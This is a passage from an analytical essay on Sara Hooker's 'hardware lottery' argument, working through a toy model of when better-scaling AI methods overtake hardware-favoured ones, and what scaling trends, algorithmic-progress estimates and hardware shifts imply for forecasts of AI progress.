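In *The changing space of optimization*, the slides for a 2025 summer-school lecture, Hooker warned against "blindly following" the bitter lesson because researchers still don't understand how model size affects performance on new examples. She argued that returns to compute are now decreasing and that the next breakthrough may need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm. But decreasing returns are compatible with Sutton's argument. If each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, every improvement needs more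 compute than the last, but steady progress can still be affordable if the price of compute falls exponentially.

Hooker now has a financial interest in this question. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes her company, Adaption Labs, as a bet on smaller models.

### How long can a better method lose?

A simple illustrative model can show when waiting for more compute lets a method that fits the hardware poorly overtake the favoured one. Suppose the favoured method's error is C^(−a), where C is the compute a given budget buys on hardware that suits it. A rival improves faster with compute, so its exponent b is larger than a, but its poor hardware fit means the same budget buys only C/k useful operations. Its error is therefore (C/k)^(−b). Compute is measured in units that make the two errors equal at C = 1 if k is 1, so without a hardware penalty the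 rival would lead at every larger scale.

With the penalty, the two errors are equal when C^(b−a) = k^b, so the rival overtakes at

C = k^(b/(b−a)).

Let a be 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the error by about 3.4%. (Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite around 5% for neural networks.) The table gives the overtaking point for three rivals and the time needed to reach it, starting from one unit of compute. The growth rates come from the forecast *Slowdown After 2028*, which estimates that the compute of the largest AI training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while funding rises, and would grow 1.4-fold a year if funding stopped rising and only chips improved.

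| Rival's exponent b | Penalty k | Compute needed to overtake | Years at 3.55-fold growth | Years at 1.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 100 units | 3.6 | 14 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 1,000,000 units | 10.9 | 41 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 15,625 units | 7.6 | 29 |

A fixed penalty only delays a method that scales better, as Sutton would expect. But the length of the delay is extremely sensitive to how much better the method scales, and it can easily be longer than anyone is willing to fund. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, continuing the current pace would require a $140 billion training system in 2028 and a $770 billion one by 2030, and the 2030 system probably won't be built unless AI becomes much more capable first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will increase spending in steps, checking the returns from products before they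 spend more. A rival method that performs worse at every scale below a million units would have trouble staying funded through several of these steps.

A rival method's supporters could make their case earlier by measuring how fast each method improves instead of which one is ahead. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the favoured method's error falls by 29%, while the error of the rival with b = 0.06 falls by 34%. Careful experiments could detect that difference well before the rival takes the lead. Investors would still have to believe that both trends will continue for several more orders of magnitude of compute.

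If the exponents are equal, waiting doesn't help. If methods A and B from the earlier illustration keep the same ratios at every scale, B takes four times as long as A however cheap computing becomes. This case may be common. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but that the advantage of Adam, now a standard rule for adjusting weights, over an older rule stayed roughly constant, as did the difference between modern and older versions of the Transformer. An idea that offers only a constant saving can lose permanently to a worse one unless somebody reduces its hardware penalty.

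The model leaves out a lot, including limits on data and any minimum error that more compute cannot remove. Most importantly, it leaves out that k changes as engineers redesign chips and software. Halving k from 10 to 5 makes the rival with b = 0.06 overtake at one sixty-fourth of the compute, so a few better kernels could let it overtake more than a decade sooner.

The penalty can also grow. Suppose a fixed budget buys the favoured method 40% more useful operations each year because new chips suit it. The rival with b = 0.06 then never overtakes it unless its own figure grows by more than 32% a year, even though the rival would win at equal useful computation.

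Chip designers have the strongest reason to reduce penalties for ideas that already have customers. In 2020 Hooker noted that existing chips could not exploit pruning, which removes individual weights from a trained network. She predicted that new chips would soon do so, because there was wide agreement that pruning helps compress networks. Ideas outside the mainstream lack that backing. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg therefore propose making accelerators more general and easier to program, as Nvidia did with its graphics chips before neural networks became a major use for them. This would reduce the penalty even for ideas nobody has had yet, but chip makers would have to accept extra cost before knowing which of them were any good.

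## What does the hardware lottery imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Hooker's 2020 essay contains four loosely worded, undated expectations, and their record to late 2026 is mixed. She wrote that the returns from making neural networks larger were already falling in many subfields, and she thought scaling them up to human-like intelligence might be too expensive. She also thought the next breakthrough might need a different combination of algorithm, hardware and software, and she expected the gap between ideas that suit the hardware and ideas that don't to grow.

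### Scoring the essay

Hooker illustrated diminishing returns from adding parameters with two image-recognition networks. The newer one had nearly twice as many parameters (41.1 million against 21.8 million) but was only slightly more accurate (80% against 78.8%). Returns like these are normal for neural networks. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a language model's accuracy as the inverse of its error in predicting text, and finds that it grows with the 1/20th power of compute. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the writer Gwern argues that since returns have always diminished, "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known trend predicts.

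By that standard, returns have not diminished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the trend has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The report adds that the trend predicts technical scores, not commercial value. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the trend predicted.

Small reductions in error have also brought large gains on difficult tasks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached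 94% by September. The four sources of progress he named in 2025 have all kept working: training on text, reinforcement learning, extra computation while answering, and software that turns models into agents.

The essay's expectation about cost has held up less well. Hooker compared scaling up neural networks to building a ladder to the moon, because the brain runs about 85 billion neurons on roughly as much energy as an electric shaver. She put the cost of training GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, at more than $12 million. Frontier models now cost hundreds of millions, and companies have paid that and got results in mathematics that few experts expected so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium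 Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

Using a model of a given ability has become much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. The decline is fastest for new abilities, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Intelligence can run on far less energy, as it does in the brain, but the inefficiency of neural networks has not made them unaffordable.

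Hooker's expectation of a different combination of hardware, software and algorithms is hard to judge right or wrong because she called it only "possible", though she called it "very possible" in her 2025 lecture slides. The main advances since 2020 changed the algorithms and the software around them but still run on the same kind of matrix-multiplying chips, so they amount to at most half of what she had in mind.

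The widening gap is the most plausible of the four, though nobody has measured it from year to year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. Since most of that compute goes to neural networks that suit GPUs and TPUs, an idea that needs a different chip has fallen further behind in resources. The software gap has narrowed for established models, as TorchTPU shows.

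### What the winner's success leaves open

None of this shows that a rival to the Transformer would have done worse with the same support. In the earlier notation, forecasters have seen how P(e × B) changed for one family of methods as its budget B grew enormously. For most rivals, B stayed small and e stayed low, so nobody can tell, even from a score of 94% on FrontierMath, what their P would have been at the same number of useful operations.

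The record counts against the claim that neural networks would soon stall without a replacement. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, traces the phrase "hitting a wall" to an essay of March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and notes a second round of reports of a wall in late 2024. Forecasters therefore have plenty of evidence about how far neural networks can go but very little about whether another approach could go further.

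### The slow death of scaling

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay in circulation by January 2026, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She repeats the Falcon and Llama comparison from her 2024 paper and adds that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. She credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as training models to follow instructions, letting them reason step by step and having them look up documents. She expects further progress from computation done while a model answers, from synthetic data and from better interfaces.

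Hooker compares new small models with old large ones, so her comparisons mostly measure how much methods improved in between. Measuring the effect of size would require comparing small and large models built with the same methods. Better methods usually help large models too, and Hooker acknowledges in her 2025 slides that the largest models rank highest on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Her evidence is encouraging for people with small budgets, but it doesn't show that larger budgets no longer produce better models.

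*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) does derive such a forecast from falling returns. In their model, even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's eventually has little advantage in capabilities. But the model assumes a fixed task, predicting the next word of a fixed kind of text. Companies now also train AI models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the same limit may not apply.

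Hooker's other main argument is that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, reliably predict only a model's error on text during its initial training. Her essay calls results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent", as quoted by the investor Dubach in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026). Part of the problem may be the forecasting method. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), researchers fitted formulas to models below a compute cutoff and used them to predict the benchmark scores of larger models. They tried cutoffs between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10²² operations and counted an average error below 10% as success. Simple power laws worked over a wide range of cutoffs. Two-stage methods, which usually predict the error on text first and then convert it into a score, were less reliable. Hooker's objection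 still applies to abilities that no benchmark measures yet.

### Counting the same progress twice

Many forecasts multiply the growth in compute by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying that by 4.1-fold annual growth in compute gives nearly 12-fold annual growth in what forecasters call effective compute. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of progress are independent.

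*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives strong reasons to doubt this. It first tries to account for the 22,000-fold gain with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model at a time, measuring how much compute each version of a small Transformer needs to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements together was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM. Published estimates put the contribution of innovations it could not test, such as better data, at less than another factor of ten.

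The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale, explains much of the rest. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and training data better accounts for a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. With the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, untested innovations or errors in the extrapolation. Extrapolation error is a concern because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

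So a large part of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have been a few inventions becoming more valuable as budgets grew. The study's example is Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each input. If their compute grows on trend, their advantage over an LSTM rises by 63% a year without any new inventions, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

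If the advantage over the LSTM depends on compute, a forecast that treats the two as independent will be too high when growth in compute slows. Suppose compute has been growing 4.1-fold a year and the advantage 1.63-fold, so that the advantage is proportional to compute to the power of about 0.35. If growth in compute then falls to 1.4-fold a year, a forecaster who assumes the advantage will keep growing 1.63-fold expects effective compute to grow 62-fold in five years, or (1.4 × 1.63)^5. But the advantage would grow only 1.12-fold a year, and effective compute would grow about 10-fold over the five years.

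Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if a company compares its methods with those of a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the measured gain must come from new ideas. Davidson is guessing that AI companies measure progress this way, and asks them to publish the data. The argument doesn't apply to forecasts that rely on comparisons across a decade, because compute grows much more over that period.

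The hardware lottery adds another error, because these efficiency figures count operations and leave out utilisation. In the earlier illustration, method B needs a tenth of method A's operations but takes four times as long. A forecaster who multiplied B's tenfold reduction in operations by the growth in chip speed would predict a large speedup that users wouldn't see. Conversely, FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on GPUs, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress on this measure.

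### Betting on continuity

Switching costs make it likely that AI will run on similar hardware for the next few years. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, and Hooker notes that it is economically viable only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers are therefore already working on many of the accelerators that will be on sale in 2029 with today's models in mind.

One way to estimate the probability of a hardware shift is to count past ones. In the 14 years since 2012, no leading approach to AI has required a new kind of chip. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of events that have not happened yet, gives a 3/18, or 17%, chance of one in the next three years. A forecaster could reasonably go as low as 5%, because a serious challenger would need factories, software and customers, and signs of these would probably appear well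 in advance. The best early signal would be large repeat orders for chips not built around matrix multiplication.

This forecast is about hardware and shouldn't be extended to the pace of progress or to how long the Transformer will last. Many of Todd's forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. The kind of hardware stayed the same throughout. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumed smooth gains in efficiency and very fast progress, has done better than most. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The Transformer replaced the LSTM without a new kind of chip, and could be replaced without one too.

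### Reading old failures

An idea's failure is weak evidence against it if the idea never had suitable hardware. Suppose a forecaster thinks an idea has a 20% chance of being good. On suitable hardware, a good idea might fail 30% of the time and a bad one 95%. By Bayes' rule, a failure would then lower the forecaster's estimate to about 7%. On unsuitable hardware, a good idea might fail 90% of the time and a bad one 99%, so a failure would lower the estimate only to about 18.5%.

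Neural networks in the 1990s fit this description, but they are the best-known example because they eventually succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of neglected ideas that later got the right hardware and failed again. Capsule networks never had good kernels, but they also did poorly in a robustness comparison that didn't depend on speed. If an idea has an 18.5% chance of being good, which is an untested estimate, it is still probably a bad one.

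Poor tuning is another reason to discount old failures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that researchers took years to find the best way to scale Transformers, while very little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Many researchers believed that an older rule for adjusting weights was inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, until experiments with better settings nearly closed the gap.

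Before dismissing an idea, a forecaster should check how fully it used the hardware, how much tuning it received and whether anyone tested it at several sizes. If its results improve faster with compute than the favoured method's do, the forecaster should raise its probability of success, even if it is still behind. These checks may miss methods that help only at scales nobody has tried. But the Transformer, the most valuable known example of an advantage that grows with scale, was already ahead of the LSTM in small experiments.

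### Allowing for jumps

A trend line can miss the effect of a new chip or software that suddenly makes an old idea practical to run, as GPUs did for neural networks around 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to Transformers, and concludes that progress comes less smoothly than exponential trends suggest. Epoch AI's cost figures, however, fall fairly steadily, perhaps because they combine many separate improvements. Jumps can also happen without new hardware. The study cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

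A hardware jump is easier to judge as the years of ordinary growth needed to match it. The table gives those years for a fivefold speedup, which better kernels might provide, and for the 55-fold speedup that Raina measured on GPUs in 2009.

| Growth in compute | Fivefold speedup | 55-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a decade (CPUs, 1980–2010) | 7.0 years | 17.4 years |
| 4.1-fold a year (notable models recently) | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |
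| 1.4-fold a year (better chips, constant funding) | 4.8 years | 11.9 years |

These are gains for the idea that was held back. The best available systems improve only if that idea overtakes the leading approach, so the visible jump would be smaller than these gains.

A surprise jump in AI progress is more likely to come from software than from hardware. By Hooker's account, hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop, which gives forecasters plenty of warning. AI agents that write kernels could, within weeks, remove the penalty on an idea that runs poorly on existing hardware. A forecaster could track how long agents take to bring an unfamiliar operation up to, for example, 40% utilisation, and raise the probability of a jump as that time falls. While budgets grow fourfold a year, a fivefold speedup saves only about a year of waiting. If funding levels off, the same speedup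 would save almost five years.
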